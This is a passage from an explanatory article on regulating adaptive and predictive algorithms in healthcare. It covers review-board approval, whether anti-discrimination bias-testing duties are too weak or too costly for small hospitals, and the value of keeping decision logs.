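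Researchers normally need the review board's approval before changing a study. With an adaptive algorithm, the board in effect approves the procedure for making changes, as the FDA does with a change control plan. Its members would need to see the algorithm's reward, the limits on its probabilities and its fallback, not just a description such as "personalised messages". A company that experiments on its own customers without federal funding usually doesn't need this approval, unless it is testing a product the FDA regulates.

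### Are the duties too weak or too costly?

One argument that the duties are too weak is that the strictest rules apply to medical devices and hospitals, whereas many learning algorithms are in lifestyle apps. Section 92.210 does not require even hospitals to test results by group or publish any findings. Members of a harmed group may never learn that they have grounds for complaint, since each person sees only their own prompts. Emily Bembeneck, who co-wrote the playbook, said in Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* that better regulation is one of the best ways to address the problem.

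Voluntary effort has led more hospitals to test their models for bias. The share testing most of their models rose by 13 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, before the duties to search and mitigate took effect. However, some hospitals may have been preparing for those duties, and independent hospitals hardly improved.

Critics who consider the duties too expensive worry most about small organisations. Suppose a small hospital uses an algorithm to predict a condition. Each year, 500 of the patients assessed turn out not to have it, including 50 from a minority, and the algorithm wrongly flags about 20% of the 500. The estimated gap in false alarm rates between the groups would have a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the hospital could reliably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more. It would be paying for a test that misses most of the gaps that matter. If the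 expense led the hospital to give up a useful algorithm, all its patients would lose out, including those from the minority.

Liu and colleagues note that hospitals rarely monitor the accuracy of the clinicians whom an algorithm assists or replaces. A rule that burdens only software could lead hospitals to return decisions to people whose biases nobody measures. Section 1557 partly avoids this problem by covering paper tools, but it doesn't require anyone to audit a doctor's unaided judgement.

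Cost is a strong argument against requiring every hospital to run its own statistical tests, but a much weaker one against requiring records, because saving a probability with each decision costs almost nothing once the software exists. Vendors already serve many hospitals, so they or a public body could pool the records and test for gaps that no single hospital could detect. For an adaptive algorithm, the most valuable duty would be to keep this log, because tests can be run later only if the records were saved at the time.
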